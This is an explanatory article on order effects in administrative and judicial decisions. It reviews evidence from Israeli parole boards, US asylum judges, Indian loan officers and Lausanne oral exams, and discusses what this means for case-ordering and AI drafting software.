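# Order-effect bias in administrative decisions and the design of automated decision support

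## What an order effect is, and when it is an error

An order effect is a change in the decision on a case caused only by the order in which the decision-maker sees cases, options or documents. Order effects have many chances to arise in administrative work because officials mostly work through queues of asylum claims, parole requests, loan files, grant interviews, inspections or exam papers. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have looked for them in many such settings and found them in some, though their sizes vary widely. These results matter for software as well as for people because in many offices a program now sets which file comes up next and what appears at the top of the screen.

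*Order Bias in Sequential Presentation?* (Kim and Park, 2024) starts from a government officer who reads research proposals from venture companies one after another and decides which should get public money. Suppose one proposal has a good idea but a thin budget, and reasonable readers could disagree about funding it. The officer might read it in the morning, straight after refusing a hopeless application, or in the afternoon, straight after approving an excellent one. The applicant will never learn which. If the same proposal's chance of funding differs between the two positions, that difference is an order effect.

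Cases in a queue are independent if the facts of one carry no information about the merits of another, and approving one does not reduce what is available for the others. An official's decisions on independent cases are free of order effects if each case has the same probability of approval whatever order the cases arrive in. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) uses a two-case version of this definition, in which an adjudicator shows an order effect if the decisions differ when the cases arrive as A-B and when they arrive as B-A.

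The definition is about probabilities, so inconsistency alone is not an order effect. An official who decided every file by tossing a coin would decide badly but show no order effect, because order would not change the probability of any decision.

An official can read a file for the first time only once, so researchers mostly look for order effects across many cases. If cases arrive in random order and merit alone decides them, an official's last decision should not help to predict the next one. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) uses this test to study asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The test can mislead when researchers pool the records of officials with different base rates. In New York's immigration court, over the same four years, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three others in more than 80%.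 If their records are pooled, a grant predicts that the same judge will grant the next case too, because it probably came from one of the generous judges. Researchers therefore have to account for each official's own base rate first. They also have to check that the cases really came in random order, which is the central question in the dispute over parole boards.

### Three kinds of order effect

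A *serial position effect* depends on a case's place in the sequence, such as first, tenth, or last before a break. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite figure skating, where performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. In a competition with ten or twenty skaters, this can give the last skater a large advantage over the first.

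*Carryover* is an order effect that depends on the previous case or decision. It is negative if it pushes the next decision the other way and positive if it pushes it the same way. The best-known example of negative carryover is in asylum judges' decisions. Radbruch and Schiprowski's *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* also found it in high-stakes admission and hiring interviews. A candidate's assessment falls as the quality of the interviewer's other candidates rises, and the candidate immediately before has a particularly large influence.

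The order of options or documents *within* one case can also matter, such as whose name tops the list or which statement opens the file. Most legal research on order is of this type and tests whether early evidence weighs more (primacy) or late evidence does (recency). *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that most experiments found recency, though some found primacy and at least one found both.

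Any of these effects may be absent. Kim and Park used records of about 8,100 applicants to a Korean university that set the interview order at random. In their main model, the largest drift in scores from the front of the queue to the back was 0.15 of a point on a five-point scale. Carryover was no larger. It was distinguishable from zero in only one skill, where an extra point for one interviewee was associated with about 0.05 of a point more for the next.

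### Merit, position and carryover in one formula

A simple model puts place in the sequence and carryover side by side:

*log-odds of approval = merit + position + carryover × previous decision*

The previous decision is coded as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The position term is whatever the official adds or subtracts because of the file's place in the sequence. Merit is everything that ought to affect the decision.

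Log-odds express a probability on a scale where separate influences on a decision can be added together. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, so a 50% chance of approval gives odds of 1, an 80% chance gives 4, and a 95% chance gives 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these odds, which are 0, about 1.39 and about 2.94. Adding or subtracting a given amount from the log-odds can never take the probability below 0% or above 100%. It changes the probability a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends.

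If the carryover is −0.3, an approval multiplies the next applicant's odds of approval by about 0.74, regardless of the merit of their file.

| Chance of approval after a refusal | Chance after an approval | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 15.6% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 5.2 |
| 95% | 93.4% | 1.6 |

The borderline applicant drops from 50% to about 43%, and the strong one only from 95% to about 93%. The loss is roughly the size of the push times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability, so it is largest when *p* is one half. The loss is therefore far greater for each borderline applicant than for each clear one. In an office with a thousand strong files and a hundred borderline ones, though, the push would change more decisions among the strong files (about 16) than among the borderline ones (about 7). Chen and colleagues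 found the same pattern in umpires, who were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the call is hardest.

The figure of −0.3 is realistic, though it comes from software. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three language models the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders and asked them to accept or reject each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a raw gap of about −0.3 in log-odds. Li and Ding then fitted a model of the form above, with one term for the first place in the batch and another for how strict the judge was across that batch.

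The formula includes only whether the previous decision was a yes or a no, but the interviewers in Radbruch and Schiprowski's data reacted to how good the previous candidate was. It also leaves out everything before the last case, while two of Li and Ding's three models needed the last three cases. And it doesn't show which probability is correct. The same file has a 50% chance of approval after a refusal and a 43% chance after an approval, and the official may have been too generous after the refusal rather than too harsh after the approval.

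### When order may legitimately matter

The definition above assumed independent cases, but some cases are not independent, most obviously when precedent links them. A tribunal that decides a claim differently on Thursday because a higher court ruled on Wednesday has followed the law. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* distinguishes this from arbitrary order effects, and separates binding rulings by a higher court from rulings by an equal court, which are only persuasive. It also raises the concern that if later courts must follow the first ruling in a new area, and the arbitrary order of cases influenced that ruling, then precedent extends that influence to every later case.

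A fixed budget has a similar effect. If a fund can pay for ten projects and approves acceptable applications as they arrive, the eleventh acceptable application fails because of its place in the order. The official has made no mistake if the fund announced that rule in advance. In *Unveiling Bias in Sequential Decision Making*, David, Cochran and Zayas-Cabán (2023) studied 27,831 visits to a hospital emergency department, where a physician at the door sends each patient either to a traditional room or to an area for less urgent cases. The choice for one patient significantly affected the care of later patients. They call any such influence "sequential bias", but a physician who keeps a scarce room free for a sicker patient is acting correctly. Transplant teams with too few organs are in the same position.

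The timing of earlier approvals helps distinguish a budget from carryover. If an official is rationing approvals, the next decision should depend on how many have been granted, regardless of whether the latest was granted a minute ago or four files ago. Chen and colleagues used this contrast to test whether unspoken quotas could explain their results.

Learning is the hardest to classify. An official in the first week, or with a new type of application, has to work out what "above average" means from the files seen so far. In Wang and Pananjady's model, the score depends on a candidate's place in the queue and rank among the candidates up to that point. They prove that, under certain assumptions, scoring this way is the best an evaluator can do with the information available. The official is therefore reasoning well, but early candidates still get a less precise score than late ones, and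 a strong early candidate can lose the place because the first scores are cautious. It seems fairest to call this a fault of the procedure, which calibration can reduce. Wang and Pananjady note that full-time graders of a standard admissions essay see so many scripts that they hardly need to adjust their scale any more.

Outside these situations, dependence on order conflicts with the rule that agencies must treat like cases alike. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a US federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, called this rule a "fundamental norm of administrative procedure." An agency that makes an exception for one party must make the same exception for a similar party or point to a relevant difference. The D.C. Circuit (2026) applied this rule against a commission that had been inconsistent about letting parties join a case late and had not explained why.

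A practical test for error is whether the official could give the reason in the decision letter. An official could write that a higher court has since ruled otherwise, or that the fund is exhausted, but not that they had just approved somebody else. This is also why the courts' rule does so little against order effects in practice. A party can win by pointing to a similar case that went the other way, but a seven-point shift on a borderline file doesn't produce such a case. The letter will also contain good reasons for refusal, since a borderline file offers reasons for either outcome.

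### Chance variation and systematic disparity

Suppose an office has the carryover of −0.3 and shuffles its queue every morning. Every applicant is equally likely to land behind an approval, so the harm is chance variation. Now suppose that its officials are also a little stricter with the first file of the day, and that the office sorts by surname instead of shuffling. Someone called Abbott who applies every year will probably be treated more strictly each time, while someone called Young almost never will. The result is a systematic disparity, meaning a disadvantage that repeatedly falls on the same people.

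Systematic disparity is usually the more serious complaint, because it accumulates and can line up with ethnicity, language or income. But chance variation can also be large. The New York judges were assigned cases at random, and a refugee's chance of success differed by more than 70 percentage points between the most and least favorable judges, several times any difference in the table above. Such variation averages out only for people who face many decisions, and most asylum seekers get one first decision. Wang and Pananjady make a similar point about competitions, where a random order is fairer in some aggregate sense, but any one competition takes place in one particular order.

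Chance variation and systematic disparity also call for different checks. An audit that compares approval rates between groups will miss chance variation, which affects every group equally. It will detect a systematic disparity only if the auditor compares the right groups, and few auditors break down their figures by initial letter.

### What decision-support systems do

A decision-support system orders, displays, scores or comments on cases, but a human official makes the decision. Systems that order cases build the official's worklist. According to *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses analytics to sort visitor-visa applications and pass the non-routine ones to officers by level of complexity. In Britain, a Home Office tool called IPIC picks out migrants and recommends them for particular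 decisions or for enforcement, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. Systems that display cases can be simpler. Chinook, an Excel-based tool with no artificial intelligence, assigns Canadian officers a batch of applications and shows each applicant's details in a single window, where the officer can also prepare the decision and any reasons for refusal. IRCC's *Processing aids* says Chinook has raised the number of applications processed by up to 35% in some offices.

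Scoring adds a number or category to a case, such as the risk score that some US judges see before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Researchers usually test such scores by showing them in a random selection of cases and treating each case as independent of the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) questions whether the cases are independent, because a judge who sees the score in only some cases and wants to be consistent may ignore it in all of them or guess it where it is missing. Either response would be carryover caused by the software.

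Drafting is the newest function. The British Home Office has one tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and another that searches its country policy notes and answers in prose. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots the tools saved 23 and 37 minutes per case respectively, and that specialists removed 9% of the interview summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. All asylum caseworkers have had both tools since April 2026. Both use a language model to write new text, so they can omit or reframe facts that bear on the decision, an objection raised in Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

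## Place in the session: fatigue, breaks and the parole-board dispute

Fatigue is the usual explanation for serial position effects over a working day. Deciding takes effort, and an official who has decided twenty cases may have less to give the next one. According to this account, a tired official falls back on the default, the outcome that stands if nobody changes it, which for a prisoner asking for parole is staying in prison. Psychologists call the general idea mental depletion, and many call its effect on long runs of choices decision fatigue. It has some support from German car buyers, who accepted more of the manufacturer's standard options late in a long series of choices than early in it.

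If the fatigue account is right, officials should favour the easier decision as they tire. In most offices that is refusal, so approvals should fall as a session goes on and recover after a rest. But where a refusal needs two pages of reasons and an approval needs one tick, a tired official should approve more.

### The Israeli parole boards

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average and presided over two boards that handle about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker sat with each judge as advisers. About 78% of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment, such as the removal of a tracking device.

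A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The first break, for a sandwich and fruit, began around ten o'clock and lasted 38 minutes on average. Lunch began around one or two and lasted 57 minutes on average. The judge chose when to stop, so the breaks divided the day into three sessions of very uneven length. The first break came after anywhere from 2 to 28 cases.

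The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more generous at the start of a session than at the end. Board members had apparently not noticed the pattern. When Danziger and colleagues asked 16 of them how the order of cases related to the rulings, 15 said there was no relation, and one thought that approvals rose during a session.

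To check whether differences between prisoners explained the fall, Danziger and colleagues fitted a log-odds model like the one above. They measured merit by the severity of the offence, the months served, the number of earlier prison terms and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They also included the prisoner's sex and ethnicity and gave each judge a separate baseline. The position effect remained. Each further case in the day lowered the log-odds of approval by 0.078, so ten more cases cut the odds by a little over half. The log-odds for the first case after lunch were 2.87 higher than for later cases in that session, which multiplies the odds by almost 18. This advantage had gone by the third case after lunch.

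They also tested for an unspoken quota and found the opposite pattern, since a generous morning made a later approval more likely.

The evidence that tiredness caused the fall is indirect, because Danziger and colleagues did not measure the judges' tiredness or mood. Approvals took longer than refusals (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts (90 words against 47), so refusing does look like the easier option. When the researchers put the minutes elapsed and the number of decisions into one model, only the number of decisions mattered. They took this as a hint that deciding itself was tiring, though the two measures rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. The finding is popularly called the "hungry judge effect", but Danziger and colleagues did not claim that hunger was the cause. The judges ate at every break, so the effect of food can't be separated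 from the effect of rest.

The fall to zero in the parole study also depends on how the researchers presented the data. Their chart leaves out the last 5% of the data from each session because few sessions were long enough to fill the later positions. In their supplement, the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when they include only 80% of the cases in each session. So roughly the last 20 points of the fall come from a small number of cases at the ends of sessions.

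### Who came last in the queue

The result is an order effect only if the late cases were as strong as the early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were. A prisoner's place in the queue depended on when his lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in. The records fit this account fairly well. The first three and last three prisoners in a session averaged almost the same number of earlier prison terms (1.91 and 1.95), and about 98% of each group had a rehabilitation programme.

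Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) disputed this in a letter to the same journal, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five officials of the prison service and court administration, who told them the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish the cases from one prison before it took a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's own data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The original regressions had not included legal representation.

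If every session began with represented prisoners and ended with unrepresented ones, and early and late cases were otherwise alike, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judge never tired. That is a large artefact, but it is less than a third of the fall that Danziger and colleagues reported. Grouping by prison could add to the artefact if some prisons sent stronger cases than others and those cases tended to come early in a session.

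Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso replied that the downward trend remained after they controlled for representation. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) points out that they did not report whether the trend was as steep as before, and he thinks it unlikely that it was.

### Stopping before a long case

Glöckner's own objection would hold even if the cases arrived in random order. Approvals take about two minutes longer than refusals, so he simulated a judge who made no errors but avoided starting a long case just before a break.

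1. He generated 10,000 cases in random order and made 36% of them deserve approval, which was the approval rate in the real data.
2. He gave each case a duration, with a longer average for approvals than for refusals, as on the real boards.
3. The simulated judge had 60 minutes for each session and took the cases in order. If the next case would have run past the limit, she ended the session and heard that case first after the break.
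4. He then worked out the share of approvals at each position in the session.

The approval rate fell from about 45% in first place to almost nothing in the last places, although the judge decided every case correctly. This happened because the time left before the break limited which cases she could start. Almost any case fits in 15 minutes, but only 12% of the cases that deserve approval fit in five, compared with 46% of the others. Out of 100 waiting cases, about 4 approvals and 29 refusals would fit in five minutes, so a case started then has only a 13% chance of approval. The judge opens the next session with the long case she put off, which is why the approval rate jumps after the break.

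In this simulation, no prisoner is worse off for being heard late in a session. A deserving prisoner with a long case waits until after lunch and then gets parole. Only the timing of approvals changes, but the chart looks the same as if the judge had become harsher.

Glöckner's explanation is weakest in assuming that the judge knows roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner replies that a rough guess would be enough, and that a judge could base one on the amount of paperwork, the presence of a lawyer or the name of the prison. He also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the time limit, and the fall in approvals disappeared. A fall of about 15 points returned when he made neighbouring rulings slightly similar and cut off the last 5% of each session, as in the original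 chart. The case that runs past the limit is more likely than usual to be long, and long cases are more often approvals, so trimming the ends of sessions removes too many approvals.

Glöckner concludes that timing and trimming could explain between 15 and 45 points of the original fall. The range is wide because it depends heavily on what the judges could guess. Even 45 points would not explain the whole fall. The real judges began their sessions at 65%, not 45%, and they were also generous with the first case of the morning, when few postponed cases should have been waiting. He accepts that the order of cases and the judges' fatigue may have contributed to the rest. He could not check his explanation against the actual rulings because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access to the data did not allow them to share it.

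### New rulings from the same setting

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) uses newly collected rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, with records of whether each prisoner had a lawyer. It is not an independent replication, because two of its four authors had worked on the 2011 study.

| | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,112 | 804 |
| Days of hearings | 50 | 82 |
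| Requests to change prison or parole terms | included | left out |
| Postponed decisions | counted as refusals | left out |
| Requests granted overall | 36% | 58% |
| Fall within a session | about 65% to nearly 0% | about 60% to about 30% |

The position effect remains but is about half the size. With controls for the judge, the session, the day of the week and the prisoner's record, each place further back lowered a prisoner's chance of a favorable ruling by 1.4 percentage points, which would amount to about 14 points over ten places.

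The treatment of postponed decisions may account for some of the difference. In the 2011 data, 48% of the "refusals" were postponements, usually of about a month. Without them, the judges granted about 52% of the requests they decided, close to the 58% in the newer data. Meier and colleagues also found that postponements became more common as a session went on. A rise in postponements may therefore explain part of the fall in approvals in the 2011 data. Fatigue could still have caused that rise, since putting off a decision is easier than making one. But Meier and colleagues describe the postponements in their own data as administrative, and administrative delays are little evidence of how harsh a judge has become.

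Meier and colleagues also tested the two objections. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners who came later were less likely to have a lawyer. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have one than those who followed, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying these figures gives a difference of about 3 points between early and late prisoners, which is too small to explain the fall. Eleven other characteristics did not vary with position. Allowing for each prisoner's prison also made little difference, though Meier and colleagues knew the prison for only some cases.

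If Glöckner's explanation were the main one, judges would be postponing long cases until after the break, so cases at the start of a session should run longer than those at the end. Meier and colleagues found no such pattern. The fall also survived when they left out the last case or the last five minutes of every session. It shrank but did not disappear when they left out the first three or last three cases. Some weakening would be expected if timing explained part of the effect.

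It is harder to tell whether prisoners further back in the queue were worse risks in ways that the files did not record. Meier and colleagues studied whether early release leads to more or less crime, using a prisoner's place in the queue as a kind of lottery that made release more or less likely. Their main result was that, for each place further back, a prisoner was about one percentage point more likely to be back in prison by 2013. They attribute this to the longer time spent in prison. But if riskier prisoners tended to come later, that could also explain why there were fewer paroles and more returns to prison towards the end of each session.

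The estimate is large enough to raise some suspicion. Taken literally, it means that releasing a borderline prisoner early cuts his chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points, when only 42% of the whole sample returned. The margin of error is wide, and Meier and colleagues suggest that borderline prisoners may benefit unusually strongly from release. They also calculate that hidden differences between prisoners would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to cancel the effect of position on parole. This calculation assumes that the recorded differences are a good guide to the hidden ones. The law requires the judge to consider pending charges and the experts' opinion of a prisoner, but neither was in the data.

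Published accounts differ on how the queue was formed. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended on when lawyers arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's interviewees said cases were grouped by prison and by whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, and that late vans sometimes changed it. About 60% of the prisoners in the newer data had no lawyer, so the arrival of lawyers cannot have determined the whole order.

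### Oral exams in Lausanne

At the University of Lausanne's law school, the administration schedules oral exams, and neither professors nor students choose the order. In *Hungry Professors?*, Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement to look for fatigue in 14,658 exams that 76 professors marked between 2018 and 2021. A professor might examine more than 30 students in a day. Marks ran from 1 to 6 in quarter-point steps. The pass mark was 4 and the average was 4.8.

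At first sight, the professors did seem to get harsher. Average marks fell from nearly 4.9 to about 4.5 over the day, most clearly after the 22nd student. In a simple regression, marks fell by 0.0048 with each later place in the order, or about a tenth of a mark over twenty places. This decline was on the edge of statistical significance.

The slope vanished when Bergonzoli and colleagues accounted for each student's programme. Master's students scored about one full mark higher than first-year bachelor's students, and bachelor's exams made up a larger share of the late places. If the share of master's students is 10 percentage points lower at one place in the running order than at another, and the share of first-year bachelor's students is 10 points higher, the average mark is a tenth of a mark lower, even if professors are equally strict at both places. The raw slope produces the same drop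 over twenty places.

Because each student took several exams and each professor examined many students, Bergonzoli and colleagues could also compare marks after allowing for the student, professor, course and date. They estimated that marks rose by 0.001 of a mark with each later place, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is precise, with a 95% confidence interval over twenty places that runs from a fall of about 0.03 of a mark to a rise of about 0.07.

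Marks rose slightly before the lunch break and drifted slightly down after it, contrary to what the parole study would suggest. With all the controls in place, students examined between eleven and one o'clock, when professors should have been hungriest, scored about 0.06 of a mark higher than those examined first thing in the morning. Only the first student of the day seems to have been at a disadvantage, scoring about 0.07 of a mark less than expected. Fatigue cannot explain that, though caution at the start of a sequence might.

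The same mixture of programmes also made neighbouring marks look related. Without controls, a one-mark difference in the average of the last three students went with a 0.46-mark difference for the next student. With the full set of controls, this shrank to 0.05, so most of the apparent carryover came from similar exams being held close together.

The Lausanne result is strong evidence that a long day of judging doesn't always make people harsher. It is weaker evidence against decision fatigue itself, because an examiner has no obvious default. A parole judge who makes no effort leaves the prisoner in prison, but a professor still has to choose a mark, and a tired one might choose a safe mark in the middle. That would make late marks less informative without lowering the average, so comparing averages would not reveal it.

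The study is most useful as a warning about administrative records. An office's approval rate will fall through the day if it hears simple renewals in the morning and difficult first applications in the afternoon, or if it deals with represented applicants first, even if its officials are perfectly consistent. Controlling for the type of case solves the problem only if the record contains the type, as it did in Lausanne. If Bergonzoli and colleagues had not known which programme each student was in, their data would have appeared to show mild examiner fatigue.

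### Where the fatigue account stands

The size of the original parole effect has become an argument against it. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of almost two standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. Laboratory research on mental depletion has found nothing comparable. When 23 laboratories jointly repeated a standard depletion experiment with 2,142 participants, the effect was 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison isn't decisive, because a day of parole hearings is certainly more tiring than a short laboratory task, but it does make fatigue alone unlikely to explain most of the fall.

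Evidence from other settings is mixed. Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson (2016) found that voters were more likely to choose the status quo after deciding more items on the ballot, as the fatigue account predicts. Other researchers have reported signs of fatigue in medical decisions and financial analysts' forecasts. But Ori Plonsky and colleagues found that asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the parole results and suggest that the type of decision, the judges or the number of cases may explain the difference. Scores in Kim and Park's university interviews drifted only slightly.

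Even where a position effect is real, fatigue may not be the cause. Øystein Daljord, Oleg Urminsky and José-Miguel Ureta (2017) re-examined the original parole rulings and found the same main pattern. But a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant it again, which did not fit their formal model of judges who drift towards the status quo. The previous decision seems a more likely influence. A wish to be consistent with earlier decisions may also cause the drift over inspectors' daily schedules, and fatigue is only one possible explanation for why marks get lower further down the list in online grading.

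Approvals on the Israeli boards probably did fall during a session, but by far less than the famous drop from 65% to zero, and nobody has shown why. The newer estimate of about 14 points over ten places in the queue is a better guide, but it comes from one country's parole boards and still depends on the queue having been close to random. The Lausanne exams, with about eighteen times as many decisions and a clearer account of how the order arose, showed no general decline.

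What an agency should do depends on why approvals fall before a break. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges, which would help if judges refuse more because they are tired. If weaker cases come later, a break changes nothing. If judges put off long cases until after the break, an extra break only moves the approvals to another part of the day. An agency whose software already builds the worklist could find out which is happening in its own office. It would have to assign cases to places at random, fix the number of cases before each break in advance, and count postponements separately from refusals. Officials could then no longer choose a stopping point to suit the next case, and any remaining fall in approvals would be much harder to attribute to how the cases were scheduled.

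## Deciding against the previous case: the gambler's fallacy and contrast

Negative carryover, in which one approval makes the next less likely, can affect even a well-rested official because it depends on the previous decision rather than on how long the official has been working.

There are two main explanations for why officials decide against the previous case. One is the gambler's fallacy, the false belief that a run of the same outcome in independent cases makes the opposite outcome more likely next. Before opening the next file, an official who has just approved a strong application expects a weaker one. The other is a contrast effect, which occurs only once the official can compare the new file with the last one. A decent application then looks poor because the one before it was excellent.

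### How a false expectation changes a decision

Chen and colleagues adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people imagine that cases come out of a small urn, to show how the gambler's fallacy could affect a decision. Suppose half of all cases deserve approval and they arrive in random order. Each new case then has a 50% chance of being good, whatever came before. An official with the gambler's fallacy acts as if drawing cases from an urn that held only ten, five good and five bad, without putting any back. After one good case, four of the remaining nine are good, so the official puts the chance that the next is good at 44%. After two good cases in a row, the chance is three in eight, or 37.5%.

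The official then reads the file and combines its contents with this expectation. By the rules of probability, lowering the expectation from 50% to 44% multiplies the odds by 0.8. Like the push in the earlier log-odds formula, this matters most for borderline files.

The model therefore predicts more carryover after a streak, and less when the file is clear or the official reads it closely. It also predicts more carryover among officials who approve about half of their cases than among those who approve or refuse almost all of them.

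Contrast doesn't require a mistaken belief about chance. An interviewer may know that candidates arrive in random order and still find a good one unimpressive after an excellent one.

### Asylum judges in the United States

The best-known evidence of negative carryover in government decisions comes from 150,357 asylum decisions that 357 judges made in 45 US immigration courts between 1985 and 2013. A hearing typically lasts several hours, and the judges decided only about two asylum cases a day. They granted 29% of applications.

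Each court assigned incoming cases to its judges at random, and each judge took them in the order they arrived, so a judge could not choose to hear a weak case after a strong one. The order of filing may not be random, since a war can send many people with similar claims to the same court at once. But that would make neighbouring cases more alike, which would hide negative carryover instead of creating it. Chen and colleagues also controlled for the latest decisions of other judges in the same court, which would reflect any such surge.

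Chen and colleagues had to adjust carefully for each judge's generosity. The obvious method is to compare each decision with the judge's average over all cases, but this creates a slight negative carryover where none exists. If a judge granted three cases out of ten and the current case is one of the three, only two of the other nine can be grants. This is the same arithmetic as in the gambler's urn, but it is correct here because the judge's total is fixed. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the current case out of the judge's average.

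| Decisions included | Number | Fall in the chance of asylum after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 150,357 | 0.5 points |
| Only where the judge usually grants 20–80% of similar cases | 80,733 | 1.1 points |
| ...and the previous case was on the same day | 36,389 | 1.6 points |
| ...and both applicants came to court by the same route | 23,990 | 3.3 points |

The "route" in the last row is whether people sought asylum on their own initiative or only after the authorities had apprehended them. The usually quoted figure of 3.3 percentage points applies to only 16% of the decisions. The estimate for all the decisions is about a sixth as large and has only borderline statistical significance. The narrower groups are worth examining because a judge who refuses nearly everyone from a certain country has little room to react to the previous case. Still, the 3.3-point estimate covers only the cases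 most open to influence.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how many decisions such a gap would reverse. Take a judge who grants half of all cases and has a gap of 3.3 points. She grants 51.65% of cases that follow a denial and 48.35% of those that follow a grant. Without carryover both figures would be 50%, so about 1.65% of her decisions come out differently because of the previous case. The general formula is:

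*share of decisions reversed = 2 × gap × approval rate × (1 − approval rate)*

For the narrowest group of cases, the result is 1.6%, which Chen and colleagues round to 2% in their introduction. For the full sample, the same formula gives about 0.2%, or one decision in 450. The calculation assumes that judges would grant asylum equally often overall without carryover between cases, and it does not show which applicants' decisions changed.

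Within the narrowest group, the effect was much stronger when consecutive applicants came from the same country. A grant then lowered the next applicant's chance by 6.2 points, compared with 2.0 points when the two came from different countries. The drop was almost 7 points for judges who granted between 30% and 70% of similar cases, and there was none for judges outside that range. The effect also seemed to weaken with experience. The drop was 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years on the bench and 1.6 points for the others, and it also shrank for individual judges as they gained experience.

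The evidence on streaks is less clear. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials, and 3.7 points less likely after a denial followed by a grant. The urn model predicts a larger drop after two grants, but the 1.8-point difference could easily be chance.

An error in grouping the records could produce the same pattern as carryover. Members of a family nearly always receive the same decision, so Chen and colleagues treated each family as one case. They had to infer who belonged together, partly from whether the decisions matched, so neighbouring cases that they counted as separate families would tend to have different outcomes. They reduced this risk by also requiring the same lawyer and the same or consecutive hearing times. More convincingly, the carryover remained between applicants of different nationalities, who are rarely relatives.

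### Loan officers on different pay schemes

The asylum records do not show whether a particular decision was right. Loan decisions can be checked against known outcomes in an experiment in India by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper, whose data Chen and colleagues reanalysed. In each session, a loan officer from a commercial bank reviewed six real applications from small businesses and approved or rejected each one. A computer showed the files in a random order that the officer could not change. The experimenters already knew how each application had turned out, and counted a loan as good if the bank had originally approved it and the borrower had not defaulted, and as bad if the bank had rejected it or the borrower had defaulted.

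The 188 officers knew that their decisions would affect only their own pay, not any borrower. The experimenters randomly assigned them to pay schemes. The table shows what an officer earned, in rupees, for each decision, and how an approval changed the chance of approving the next file. "Moderate" officers are those who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions.

| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject | Change after an approval, all officers | Change after an approval, moderate officers |
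|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | −8.1 points | −22.5 points |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | −0.7 points | −5.3 points |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | +1.0 point | −5.3 points |

On flat pay, the formula gives 2.6% of decisions reversed among all officers and 9% among moderate ones. The 9% figure is the study's most striking and one of its least secure, because moderate officers on flat pay made only about 280 of the decisions analysed. But flat pay may be closest to ordinary office work, since few salaried officials earn more for deciding a case correctly. The experimenters included it because real loan officers in India have similarly weak incentives to be accurate.

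When the previous case leads an officer to reverse a decision, the change can correct an error as well as cause one. Officers on flat pay classified about 66% of loans correctly, so reversing 2.6% of decisions adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the error rate.

Officers who spent longer on a file were less influenced by their previous decision. According to the fitted model, an approval lowered the chance of approving the next file by about 13 percentage points if the officer spent one minute on that next file, and had no effect if the officer spent about four and a half minutes. The influence was also weaker among older, more experienced and more highly educated officers. Only pay was assigned at random, so officers who spent longer on files may have been more careful in other ways too.

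Most sessions in the experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan was less likely after a good one (three of the other five) than after a bad one (four of the other five). An officer who worked this out would have been right to take the previous file into account. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely to explain the result. The officers had been told only that the files came at random from a large pool, about two-thirds of it good loans. Officers who noticed the pattern would also have had more reason to use it when accuracy paid well, yet carryover was weakest then. Carryover also barely changed when the researchers controlled for whether the current loan was good.

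In baseball, cameras record where each pitch crosses the plate, so Chen and colleagues could show that umpires made errors when they reacted to their previous call. The effect was at least as strong after obvious calls as after difficult ones, which suggests that umpires were not just making up for earlier mistakes.

### Interviewers in Germany

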